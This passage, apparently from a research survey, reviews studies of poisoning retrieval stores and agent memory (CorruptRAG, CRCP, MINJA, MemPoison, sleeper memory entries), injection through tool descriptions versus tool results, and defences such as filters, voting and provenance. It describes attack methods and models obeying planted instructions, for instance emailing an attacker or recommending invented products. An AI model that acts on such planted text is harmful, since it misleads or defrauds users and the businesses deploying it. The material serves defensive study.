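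Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared CorruptRAG with planted documents containing a direct instruction to give the false answer. When they added a warning to the prompt against following such instructions, the success rate of the documents with direct instructions fell from 78 to 63 per cent, while both versions of CorruptRAG stayed above 90 per cent. They also tested a language model as a detector. It caught 95 per cent of the documents with direct instructions and cut their success rate to 6 per cent, but it caught only 10 per cent of CorruptRAG's documents, which still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. In the CorruptRAG test, it flagged 20 per cent of the harmless material, twice the rate for the planted documents.

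Training a model to ignore orders in data has the same limit, as the recruiter's false CV showed. Unlike an order, however, a falsehood can be contradicted by better evidence. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added correct passages, PoisonedRAG's success rate with one document fell from 69 to 14 per cent. CorruptRAG's fell only from 97 to 80 per cent, because its document already described the correct answer as outdated.

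Comparing the ticket with the order record catches an inflated refund from either kind of document, but most questions have no such record to check the answer against. If a review falsely claims that the kettle is safe to use on a gas hob, the assistant may repeat the claim in an answer that refund software never checks.

### Tests on fuller search systems

Unlike the systems in these experiments, many working systems divide documents into chunks before computing embeddings, then pass the search results to a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each chunk together and keeps the best few. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested older attacks with and without these steps. The rates below are for GPT-4o on Natural Questions.

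| Attack | Simple search | Chunks and a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| CRCP, designed for the full system | 93% | 92% |

Nie and colleagues blame the failures mainly on chunking, which can separate the part of a document that attracts the search from the part that misleads the model. They measure the loss by dividing the similarity of the best chunk by that of the whole document:

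$$\text{retention} = \frac{\max_{c} s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}.$$

Here $s$ is the similarity score, $q$ the question, $D$ the planted document and $c$ one of its chunks. With chunks of 128 characters, the median retention was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.81 for CRCP, the paper's own attack. The reranker did not reliably keep chunks with retention below about 0.70.

Chunking is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a planted text in the original PoisonedRAG experiment had about thirty words plus the question, which would usually fit in a single 512-character chunk. The reranker probably had a large effect, since it ranks passages higher when they read naturally and answer the question by themselves. When Nie and colleagues designed CRCP without regard to the reranker, its success rate fell from 92 to 56 per cent. It fell further, to 43 per cent, when they dropped the requirement that each chunk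 be coherent.

The CRCP attack spreads a false claim over several passages that each make sense alone, and optimises them for many chunk sizes. The attacker does not need the victim's own models but does need similar open ones, or at least a reranker's scores. Using 128-character chunks and computing embeddings over the whole document before dividing it reduced the attack's success rate to between 70 and 77 per cent, but such short chunks may make ordinary answers worse.

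The results suggest that an ordinary search system already stops many attackers who copy a published method, but few who design their attacks for such a system. However, the test system was weak, as GPT-4o answered only 45 per cent of the questions correctly even with no attack. A system with better evidence might be more resistant. All six models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

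### Poisoned pages on the live web

Attackers on the open web do not know exactly what users will ask, and they cannot be sure that a search engine will return their page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this problem in agents that split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. The same two conditions apply to these agents.

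Searching widely gave these agents only limited protection. For 176 questions on 11 topics, between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where users post the content. The agents also retrieved the same pages repeatedly, and one retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

Without posting anything on the web, the researchers used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to one frequently retrieved page. For an agent called Co-STORM, the altered page appeared in 60.6 per cent of runs, and the invention appeared in the agent's report in 50.6 per cent of those, for an overall success rate of 30.7 per cent. Retrieval was therefore a substantial obstacle, unlike in the experiments above, where the attacker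 knew each question in advance.

In runs where the altered page appeared, the agents recommended an invented roadside-assistance company 67 to 100 per cent of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency at most 30 per cent of the time. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that the models are more sceptical of an unfamiliar currency. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, to write the reports, and a stronger model might be more sceptical generally.

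The researchers could not run the attack on commercial agents without polluting the web, so they counted the agents' citations instead. User-written pages made up 12.1 per cent of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 per cent of those from OpenAI Deep Research. Products that do the same job can therefore differ greatly in the sources they use, although a page can influence a report without being cited.

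### Who can write to a store

Experiments on planted documents usually start with the documents already in the store. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov object that this setup is often unrealistic for a private or curated collection. For example, an attacker who could edit a shop's returns policy would already have a staff account, and could probably use it to do more harm than planting a document would.

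Public wikis and forums are designed to accept contributions from anyone. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. Moderators would reverse many of these edits, but copies that applications had already saved would still contain them. After news of the deep-research study spread, a Reddit community about medical supplements recognised that it was a target of such manipulation and changed its moderation. In a simulation with 460 questions adapted from such communities, one altered page led the agent to recommend a non-existent compound 10 per cent of the time.

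The shop's reviews are nearly as open. If the shop accepted reviews only from people who had bought the product, an attacker would have to spend £34 on the kettle to plant one, but could then return it for a refund.

In many companies, hundreds of employees and contractors can add files to shared drives that look private. A new file needs no approval, and the assistant may search it alongside official policies. A dishonest employee who cannot change the expenses policy could save a second document that contradicts it.

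Inbound email is the easiest of these stores to write to, because an outsider needs only an address. An attacker could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in 2025, by sending an email to an employee. Copilot could retrieve the email later when the employee asked about a related subject, even if the employee had never opened it. An agent may also save notes from a conversation to a store, which gives outsiders a less direct way to add text to it.

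### Controlling what enters the search

Restricting who can write to a store can keep out an attacker's documents, however they are worded. Researchers have given this defence little attention. Xu and colleagues found that most of the attacks they surveyed begin in the store, but only 4 of 56 papers on defences focused mainly on it.

Leaving out everything that users write blocked the attack in the deep-research study, but it also made the reports worse, because forums often contain the most useful advice on a subject. The shop could instead search only staff-written pages for questions about refunds, since reviewers have no authority over refunds, and include reviews when a customer asks whether the kettle is noisy. A planted review could still mislead someone about the noise, but not about the returns policy. The application would have to sort the questions correctly, and a customer who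 asks about both in one message might receive passages from both collections.

### Filtering the candidates

*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) proposes FilterRAG, a filter that checks retrieved passages before the model reads them and looks for those that fit the question suspiciously well. A small language model first answers the question from each passage separately. The filter then counts how often words related to the question and that answer occur in the passage, and divides the count by the number of different words in the passage. It discards any passage that scores 0.2 or more.

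On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 88 to 3 per cent. Accuracy recovered from 11 to 76 per cent, compared with 83 per cent in a clean system. Most of the remaining gap of about 7 points comes from discarding legitimate passages, which the filter can remove because they are concise and relevant. For example, a help page with 20 different words and 5 occurrences of words related to the question and answer would score 0.25, and the filter would remove it.

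The threshold is difficult to set. These results are for GPT-4 on MS-MARCO, the largest collection, where a clean system was 85 per cent accurate:

| Threshold | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 28% |

A second version, which combines several measurements in a trained classifier, had an accuracy of 81 per cent on Natural Questions with GPT-3.5 and cut the attack's success rate to 2 per cent. The classifier must be trained on labelled examples of planted texts, and Edemacu and colleagues used examples made the same way as those in the test.

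The study tested both versions only against PoisonedRAG, with two planted and two clean passages among four candidates. If all four had been planted, even a perfect filter would have left the model with no passages. Both versions also need an extra call to a small model for every candidate, and the study does not measure this overhead.

Other defences did much worse against an attack they were not designed for. Nie and colleagues tested four of them against the attack, CRCP, including TrustRAG, which groups similar passages to find planted ones, and AstuteRAG, which compares the passages with what the model already knows. For GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the defences reduced the attack's success rate from 92 per cent to between 69 and 84. Across four models and three collections, the rate never fell below 65 per cent. AstuteRAG would help the shop even less, because a model has no prior knowledge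 of one shop's returns policy.

### Voting, and how much it can guarantee

Nie and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both describe RobustRAG, a defence that processes the retrieved passages in isolation and then combines the results. An attacker can reword a document to get past a filter, but the document still counts only once when the results are combined. RobustRAG protects the answer to a given question as long as the number of corrupted passages stays below a limit.

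A plain vote shows where such a limit comes from. The model answers the question from each of the *k* passages separately, or abstains if a passage is irrelevant, and software picks the most common answer. Suppose that in a clean store the correct answer would get $a$ votes and the runner-up $b$. If the attacker gets $m$ documents into the top *k*, they can add at most $m$ votes to a wrong answer and displace at most $m$ passages that would have voted for the right one. The right answer is certain to win if

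$$a - m > b + m, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a - b > 2m.$$

If five passages all support the thirty-day limit and planted reviews replace two of them, the limit still wins the vote by three to two. This result is guaranteed however the attacker words the reviews, provided that the model reads the genuine passages consistently, but a third planted review would break the guarantee. CorruptRAG's attempt to discredit the other passages would fail because the model processes each passage separately.

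In practice the margin is often too small for the method to guarantee the correct answer. Most of the questions that Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked had at most two relevant passages in the top five. If two passages vote for the correct answer and three abstain, a single planted document could replace one of the two and tie the vote at one each. Fetching more passages helps only if the store contains more genuine ones on the subject.

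The vote also takes five model calls instead of one, and it may fail on questions that need two passages together. For example, if one page covers sale items and another covers the Christmas extension, neither page alone is enough to tell whether a sale item bought in December is still returnable.

The shop needs to limit each person's influence, but the guarantee holds only when the attacker controls at most $m$ of the passages, and someone with three customer accounts can post three reviews. Supplying more evidence and looking for the odd one out also fail when most of the evidence comes from one person. The shop could allow each account one vote, but this helps only if accounts are hard to obtain.

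### Labels that show the source

The application can record who wrote each passage and when, and show this to the model. A label such as "customer review" may lead the model to give a claim about refunds less weight, but the model has to learn to do this, and none of the experiments above measured the effect. The application should keep the label separate from the document's text, because otherwise a reviewer could type "official policy" at the top of a review.

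Software can use the same labels more reliably because its rules don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, it can exclude reviews when a question is about refunds, or limit how many passages from one account enter the prompt. Dates need more care because a planted document is often one of the newest in the store, and a model that favours recent sources could give it more weight because of its accurate date.

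## Entries planted in an agent's memory

The shop knows who posted each review and can label it with its source. A note in the assistant's memory is harder to label because the assistant wrote it, often from material that several people supplied. A false sentence in a review can therefore reappear months later as the assistant's own record of a customer, with no sign that a stranger wrote it.

### How an assistant writes its own notes

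*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four situations in which an agent writes to its memory. Someone may tell it to remember something, or its system prompt may contain a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful. It may also summarise a long conversation when the context window fills up, and some agents turn a task they have just finished into a saved procedure. The model decides what to keep in all of these cases except the first, where the request dictates the stored words.

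The origin of a note can disappear during any of these writes. The model receives the customer's messages, search results and older notes in one context. Its summarising instructions usually don't tell it to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, and most agents don't check a note between deciding to save it and saving it.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describe the process with two functions, written here in slightly simplified notation:

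$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, u_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

Session $t$ begins with the user's message $u_t$. The read function $\rho$ searches the memory left by the previous session, $M_{t-1}$, and returns the entries $c_t$ that go into the prompt. The session record, $\tau_t$, includes the message, the tool calls, their results and the reply. When the session ends, the write function $U$ combines $\tau_t$ with $M_{t-1}$ to produce the new memory, $M_t$. A reviewer's words are part of $\tau_t$ because they arrived in a search result, and the definition does not require $U$ to record who wrote them.

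Suppose that in August a customer asks the shop's assistant about a toaster. The assistant fetches a review in which someone has written that the person asking prefers replacements to refunds. At the end of the session, the write function saves "prefers replacements to refunds" next to the genuine note from the spring that she prefers refunds to store credit.

In October her kettle leaks, and she asks the shop to put it right. The read function returns the false note because the note concerns remedies for faulty goods. The model writes "replace" on the ticket, and she receives a new kettle when she would have preferred a £34 refund. The October prompt doesn't contain the review, so an employee who inspected the prompt would find only what looked like the assistant's own knowledge of a regular customer.

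### Why a stored entry may do no harm

A planted document has to meet the retrieval and generation conditions. A planted memory must first get past the write function as well. If $W$ means that the agent stores the entry, $R$ that it retrieves the entry later, and $A$ that it acts on it, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(W)\,P(R \mid W)\,P(A \mid W, R).$$

Suppose the assistant stores the false note 90 per cent of the time, retrieves a stored note in half of later conversations, and acts on a retrieved note 40 per cent of the time. The chance of harm in one later conversation is $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.18$. A study that reported only the storage rate would give a figure five times as high. If the attacker could get the note stored every time, the chance of harm would rise only to 0.20, whereas the shop could reduce it to 0.09 by halving the retrieval rate.

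However, once a note is in memory, it has a 20 per cent chance of causing harm in each later conversation. If five such conversations were independent, the chance of harm in at least one would be $0.9 \times (1 - 0.8^5)$, or about 61 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, because a model that ignores a note once may well ignore it again. But the rate of harm per customer can still be much higher than the rate per conversation.

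### From database access to ordinary conversation

The early attacks made generous assumptions about the attacker's access. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemPoison* that AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, assumes the attacker can write directly to the agent's database. Someone with that access to the shop's memory could simply edit the customer's notes.

An attacker needs only an ordinary account to carry out MINJA, an attack Dong and colleagues published in 2025. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to save a misleading record of its own reasoning, then shortens the questions step by step until the saved record looks like a routine request. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves the record as an example to follow. Dong and colleagues reported storing such records more than 95 per cent of the time and getting the wrong answer more than 70 per cent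 of the time on most datasets, according to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). The attack reaches other people only when users share a memory. A team assistant in a workplace chat may have a shared memory, but the shop keeps a separate one for each customer.

MemoryGraft, a 2025 attack by Srivastava and He, needs no special phrase to activate the planted memory. Wang and colleagues object that the attack assumes the agent stores everything it receives, whereas many memory systems extract a few facts, rewrite them and discard the rest.

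Wang and colleagues designed the MemPoison attack for these selective systems. It joins the attacker's claim to a trigger phrase in a single coherent statement, so that the system is less likely to keep one without the other. The trigger resembles a name because models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite a text. The attack also tunes the trigger so that texts containing it have similar embeddings, which helps a later message containing the trigger retrieve the planted entry. Wang and colleagues report success rates of up to 95 per cent, depending on the setting. The attack depends on the trigger appearing in a later conversation, either because someone types it or because the agent reads it on a page.

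### Sleeper entries

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied an attacker who reaches the assistant only by adding text to a document, such as a news article or a legal filing, that the user then gives it. The added text is meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, which can stay unused until a relevant question comes up. They used one template for many documents and false memories, and improved it by having one model write candidates and another criticise the failures.

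They measured each step separately. The rates below are for memories meant to change how the assistant talks or what it recommends, tested with later questions on a related subject. The models wrote their own memories, and a separate model chose which ones to retrieve. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
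| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 94% | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 91% | 69% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 90% | 83% | 66% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 91% | 78% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96% | 95% | 85% | 78% |

GPT-5.4 stored nearly every false memory and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored fewer than two thirds, but the products for the two models are almost equal. These products are close to Pulipaka and colleagues' own end-to-end estimates, which range from 41 to 74 per cent.

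Whether a model stored a memory mattered much more when the memory was meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it uploads a file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5 per cent of these memories and GPT-5.4 stored 97 per cent. When a relevant task led to a memory being retrieved, every model acted on it at least 60 per cent of the time.

The subject of the later conversation mattered even more. When the question was unrelated to the false memory, the retrieval rate fell to 3–8 per cent for memories about conversation and 13–18 per cent for memories about actions, so a false note about remedies is unlikely to affect a customer who asks the shop for a pancake recipe.

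Pulipaka and colleagues also took 25 attacks that had already worked in their experiments and tried them on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. These tests show that the writing step works on deployed products, but an attacker should expect a lower success rate from a new attack because these 25 were chosen for having already worked.

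Such attacks can be used for commercial gain. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a marketing page that makes an assistant remember that its user prefers a particular brand of drink, which would bias its later shopping advice. Microsoft's Defender security researchers named the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning" in a February 2026 post, whose title describes it as manipulating AI memory for profit. Dash and colleagues list that post among reports of real incidents, along with 2025 reports about Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock.

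### Stored instructions without an occasion to act

A model may store an instruction but never act on it because no task calls for it. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested 29 commercial model endpoints over four sessions with simulated tools. In the first session, the user asked the agent to find and save company rules, and one of the documents it found contained a false rule about copying outgoing email to an outside address. The next two sessions were unrelated, and in the fourth the user asked for a draft of a project update. Leong counted the attack as successful if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address in any session.

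Eighteen of the endpoints did so at least once, seven of them in at least nine runs out of ten. Three others stored the address in most runs but never sent anything to it. This was not clear evidence of resistance, because these three sent almost no email to anyone; the user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no content for it. Leong then ran a follow-up in which the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send the message.

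| Model | Address in memory, draft runs | Sent to the attacker when asked for a draft | Sent to the attacker when asked to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

The follow-up changed both the content and the request, so it cannot separate their effects, but it is still good evidence that the earlier zeros came from the task. Storing an instruction and acting on it are separate events, as Leong's title suggests, but a model that only stores the instruction has not necessarily rejected it.

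The wording of the stored entry also seems to affect whether models follow it. In the follow-up, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes saved the rule as a plain instruction and sometimes saved a warning or a reminder to verify it first. They sent email to the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs with a plain instruction and in none of the other 23, some of which had no entry naming the address. This is only a correlation, since the models chose the wording themselves, but it suggests that storage rates should count only entries that repeat the attacker's instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also occasionally saved the attacker's address, but always inside a security warning.

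A fault in the experiment can also make an agent look safe. In an earlier version of the study, an error in the memory tool discarded the rule when saving it. When Leong later put the error back on purpose, GPT-5.1 sent nothing to the attacker in ten runs, whereas it sent data in all ten runs with the tool working.

### The same attack on five memory systems

The software that manages the memory affects the result as well as the model. Yang and colleagues added one instruction to one tool result in an agent's first task, then had the agent continue with ordinary tasks, each in a new session. The attacker's aims included recommending a certain hotel and transferring ten dollars. These are the results for GPT-5.6-Luna on 93 sequences of tasks, with five open-source memory systems:

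| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |

Graphiti stored the instruction almost every time, but the attack affected only 8 per cent of later tasks. Graphiti saves a full account of each session but retrieves short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the full account contained the instruction word for word, but the retrieved facts omitted it. Mem0 extracts facts before it saves anything, which may explain why it lost the instruction more often at the writing step.

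Letta's last two figures are close, which suggests that the attack affected nearly all the later tasks in a few sequences and none in the others. Letta includes a block of core memory in every prompt, so an instruction that gets into this block reaches the model without a search.

An attacker who knows the memory system can plant a more effective instruction. Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite the instruction repeatedly, using a description of each system and the results of trial attacks. The share of later tasks affected rose from 15 to 46 per cent on Letta but only from 8 to 9 per cent on Graphiti. Letta's share rose mostly because the agent obeyed the instruction more often after retrieving it.

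The planted instruction also spread, because when an agent follows it, the write function may save the agent's action as a new entry that looks like an established practice. Such an entry appeared in 18 to 40 per cent of the later tasks in which the agent retrieved the original, unrefined instruction, depending on the system. Deleting the planted instruction may therefore leave other false entries in memory.

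### How honest memories weaken an attack

Most of these experiments started with little in the agent's memory. In January 2026, Sunil and colleagues tested MINJA on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attacker tries to make the agent answer about the wrong patient. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory started with six honest entries, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to about 7 and 0 per cent.

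The legitimate entries resembled the later question more closely than the planted ones did, so the GPT-4o-mini agent retrieved the planted entries less often. Llama's memory still stored nearly all of the planted entries, but the model followed the legitimate ones. When the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three, the attack's success rate rose back to 38 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and 27 per cent on Llama.

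This usefully corrects the earlier figures, though it rests on one pair of patients and one question, with 50 wordings of the attack. Sunil and colleagues infer that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack. That doesn't follow, because a planted entry, like a planted document, competes mainly with entries on the same subject. An agent with millions of records may have only two about a particular patient.

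Yang and colleagues ran a broader test, filling the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations before the attack and mixing tasks from four kinds of work. This reduced the attack's effect on every system. On Letta, the retrieval rate fell from 56 to 8 per cent and the attack stopped working altogether. On Memora, the attack affected only 5 per cent of later tasks, but those tasks were spread over 45 per cent of the runs.

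In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments, the false memories were also stored among genuine ones, and their retrieval rate for related questions was still at least 90 per cent. An attacker can word a memory to match the questions a user is likely to ask. Genuine memories protect best when they cover the same question as the false one. A note that the customer turned down a replacement in March would contradict the false claim that she prefers replacements, but the shop's genuine note only compares refunds with store credit.

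### Controlling what the assistant saves

The simplest defence is a prompt instructing the model not to save memories based on the contents of an outside document. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several versions. The best one, refined by an automated method, cut the storage rate for memories about conversation to 6 per cent or less on all six models. When they adapted the attack to this defence, the rate on Kimi K2.6 rose from 6 to 65 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still stored nothing. Marking the outside text and adding a warning kept Kimi's rate at about 3 per cent, even against the adapted attack, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored more than half of the false memories. Developers therefore have to retest such a prompt whenever the model changes.

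A detector can inspect the document before the agent reads it. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors. The most accurate overall caught 84 per cent of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43 per cent of those that read like ordinary facts or past experience. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help. Larger models may do better. Leong found that two small judging models never flagged the false company rule, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged it every time and raised no false alarms on ten harmless documents. Leong showed each judge the same attack document 50 times, so the results are weak evidence about attacks with other wording.

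The application could also ask the user to confirm each note. A customer knows whether she prefers replacements, so she could reject a false note about that. She could not judge whether a note gave the correct address for warranty claims, and people who see many such requests may approve them without reading. Dash and colleagues tested an attack in which the planted text is an instruction to save something when the user next gives an ordinary "yes". It worked 68 per cent of the time on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and 76 per cent on HERMES, another agent. A confirmation would need to show the exact note and its source, and the application should record the answer itself rather than have the model interpret it. Neither Dash and colleagues nor Leong tested this kind of confirmation.

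### Provenance, trust scores and expiry

Dash and colleagues propose recording where each entry came from, so that the agent can discount or ignore entries from untrusted sources. They did not test this, but one of Leong's experiments shows why a label alone may be too weak. Leong preceded each recalled entry with a warning that it was sandboxed and not validated. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each still sent the email to the attacker in all 50 runs. A system prompt that forbade acting on email rules from memory stopped GPT-5.1 in every run but never stopped GPT-4.1-mini.

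Software can enforce provenance more reliably. The shop's application could accept notes about preferences only when they come from the customer's own messages, so the toaster review could never produce one. The application would have to pass the messages to the write function separately from the search results. If the model summarises both together, the software cannot trace a sentence in the summary to its source.

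Software can also remove the dangerous part of an entry. Leong tested a filter that deletes email addresses from a recalled entry unless they appear in the user's current message. The filter cut the attack's success rate from 100 per cent to zero on three small and medium-sized open-weight models. Leong calls it a proof of concept because an attacker could disguise the address.

Blocking recall does not reliably stop the attack. When Leong removed the tool for reading stored entries, the attack failed on eight of nine open-weight models. But in a further test, three models found the original document again and followed it, Mistral Large 3 in 39 of 40 runs. If the shop deletes a false note, it also has to delete the review that produced it.

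Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate memory entry a trust score between 0 and 1 to estimate its reliability. The score combined several checks, including whether the agent's answer was correct and whether the entry matched known attack patterns. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, including the honest ones, which left the agent without a memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, 54 of which were attacks. All 82 had a perfect score, so no threshold could have separated the attacks from the honest entries.

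Sunil and colleagues also reduced an entry's trust as it aged, hoping that planted entries would lose influence. Their two runs could not show whether this works, because one memory was empty and no entry in the other fell below the threshold. Age is also a poor guide to whether an entry is genuine. If the shop deleted every note after 90 days, the genuine note from the spring would be gone by early October, while the false note from August could still be there. Expiry does limit how long an undiscovered false note can do harm, unless the agent has copied it into a newer entry.

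### Useful memory and exposure

Agents that save and retrieve more are easier to attack. Dash and colleagues ran OpenClaw and HERMES with the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES has a more permissive rule for saving and puts its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model starts a search. Averaged over the kinds of attack, HERMES stored the attacker's instruction 67 per cent of the time and OpenClaw 34 per cent. Once stored, the instruction influenced a later session 65 per cent of the time on HERMES and 17 per cent on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 43 per cent for HERMES and 5 per cent for OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues did not measure how useful either memory was, so their experiment cannot show whether saving more has benefits that outweigh the added risk.

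Yang and colleagues measured both sides. The runs that began with about 48 ordinary conversations ended with a question that the agent could answer only by remembering one of those conversations.

| Memory system | Questions answered correctly | Planted instruction retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 77% | 38% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 75% | 44% | 5.3% |
| Graphiti | 70% | 5% | 1.5% |
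| Letta | 65% | 8% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 64% | 19% | 2.6% |

The two systems with the best memory were also the most exposed to planted instructions, probably because a search that finds the right conversation among dozens will also find a planted instruction. However, Graphiti answered more questions than Mem0 and retrieved the planted instruction about a quarter as often, so a developer may be able to reduce exposure without losing useful memory. With five systems and 31 sets of conversations, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

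The shop needs to store much less than a general assistant does. It could keep a few fixed fields for each customer, such as a preferred remedy and a delivery address, and fill them only from her own messages or account settings. The assistant would then have no record that she is buying a kettle for her mother, which might have helped it recommend a lighter one.

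## How much the channel decides

Filling in customer records only from customers' own messages closes one route without requiring the shop to recognise attacks. People who classify attacks disagree about whether to sort them by route or by wording. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, sorts attacks by how the attacker constructs the text and leaves out the delivery channel. According to *SoK*, the 2026 prompt injection entry from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, instead describes each attack by its delivery surface, how it spreads and its encoding.

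### The argument for the channel

The case for treating the channel as the core of an attack has four steps:

1. The channel determines who can write the content, which checks inspect it, how strongly it acts on the output and how long it lasts.
2. These four things determine whether an attack is feasible and how much harm it can do.
3. An attacker can change the wording cheaply but cannot easily gain access to another channel.
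4. The channel is therefore usually the core of an attack, and the wording is a part that the attacker can replace.

Nasr and colleagues' rewritten attacks are good evidence that wording is easy to change. But the rewriting raised success rates so much that the wording would surely count as the "core" if that meant whatever changes the success rate most. The argument works only if the core is the part that an attacker cannot easily replace, and that a defender therefore gains most by removing.

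Step 2 also leaves out what the application is allowed to do, which affects the harm as well as how the text got in. A planted review can cost the shop up to £100 each time if the assistant can pay refunds of that size by itself, but nothing if it can only answer questions, even though the channel is the same.

### One harmless sentence in four places

Suppose someone wants the shop's assistant to act on the sentence "always recommend brand X", and the assistant handles 1,000 recommendation requests each month.

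If a customer types the sentence into the chat, the model recommends brand X in that conversation. This is not an attack, because she asked for it, and her message cannot reach anyone else's conversation however she words it.

Any buyer can put the same sentence in a review. If the application fetches the review for 200 of the 1,000 requests and the model follows it 30 per cent of the time, 60 customers a month get advice that a stranger chose. If the sentence were stored in the assistant's memory for one customer, it could last for years but would affect only her. If she asks for advice four times a year and the assistant retrieves and follows the entry half the time, it changes two answers a year.

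The sentence does not work unchanged in an enforced field. In a field's description it would only be more text for the model to read, and as a fixed value it would appear word for word in the reply. To get the intended effect, someone who controls the schema would have to replace it with a "brand" field whose only permitted value is "X", and all 1,000 replies would then name brand X.

A more persuasive review might double the number of affected customers from 60 to 120, while moving the content into the schema would raise it to 1,000, which supports the argument. But the schema is also the hardest of the four places to access, and someone who can edit it could probably do more harm than promoting a kettle. Here, channels that affect more customers are harder to access, so neither factor alone is enough to rank the channels by danger.

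The example also shows that the wording sometimes has to change to fit the channel. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, has a milder version of this problem. Its seven surfaces, twelve attack techniques and five goals give 420 possible combinations, but only 169 became test cases because different surfaces allow different techniques.

### The same words by two routes

Researchers can use the same wording in both channels when both feed into the prompt. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models an attacker-controlled tool and placed an identical instruction in either the tool's description or the result it returns. They kept the attacker's goal and the scoring the same, and took the tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking work.

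Moving the attack from a tool's result to its description greatly changed its success rate on some models. On Gemini 3 Flash the rate rose from 8.8 to 74.6 per cent, while on GPT-4.1 it fell from 54.9 to 6.8 per cent. The averages across all 13 models, 37.5 and 31.5 per cent, obscure these opposite changes. The safety ranking reversed in 35 of the 78 pairs of models, so a developer who picked the safer of two models by testing tool results could easily have picked the worse one for tool descriptions.

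Most models, however, had no large hidden weakness. Testing descriptions as well as results raised a model's worst measured rate by a median of only 1.4 points. The riskier route for a given model was also fairly stable across kinds of task. When Sakib and colleagues predicted it for one kind of task from the other three, they were right 77 per cent of the time.

This is the cleanest comparison available, although it may not completely isolate the effect of the route. The model receives every tool description before it starts, but receives a tool's result only if it calls that tool. Some of the difference could therefore come from how often the instruction reached the model.

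How well the defences worked also depended on the route, as step 1 of the argument predicts. Repeating the user's request and marking untrusted text both greatly reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results, but attacks through descriptions still succeeded much more often. A filter that took the descriptions into account worked against both kinds of attack.

### Text that arrives as the user's answer

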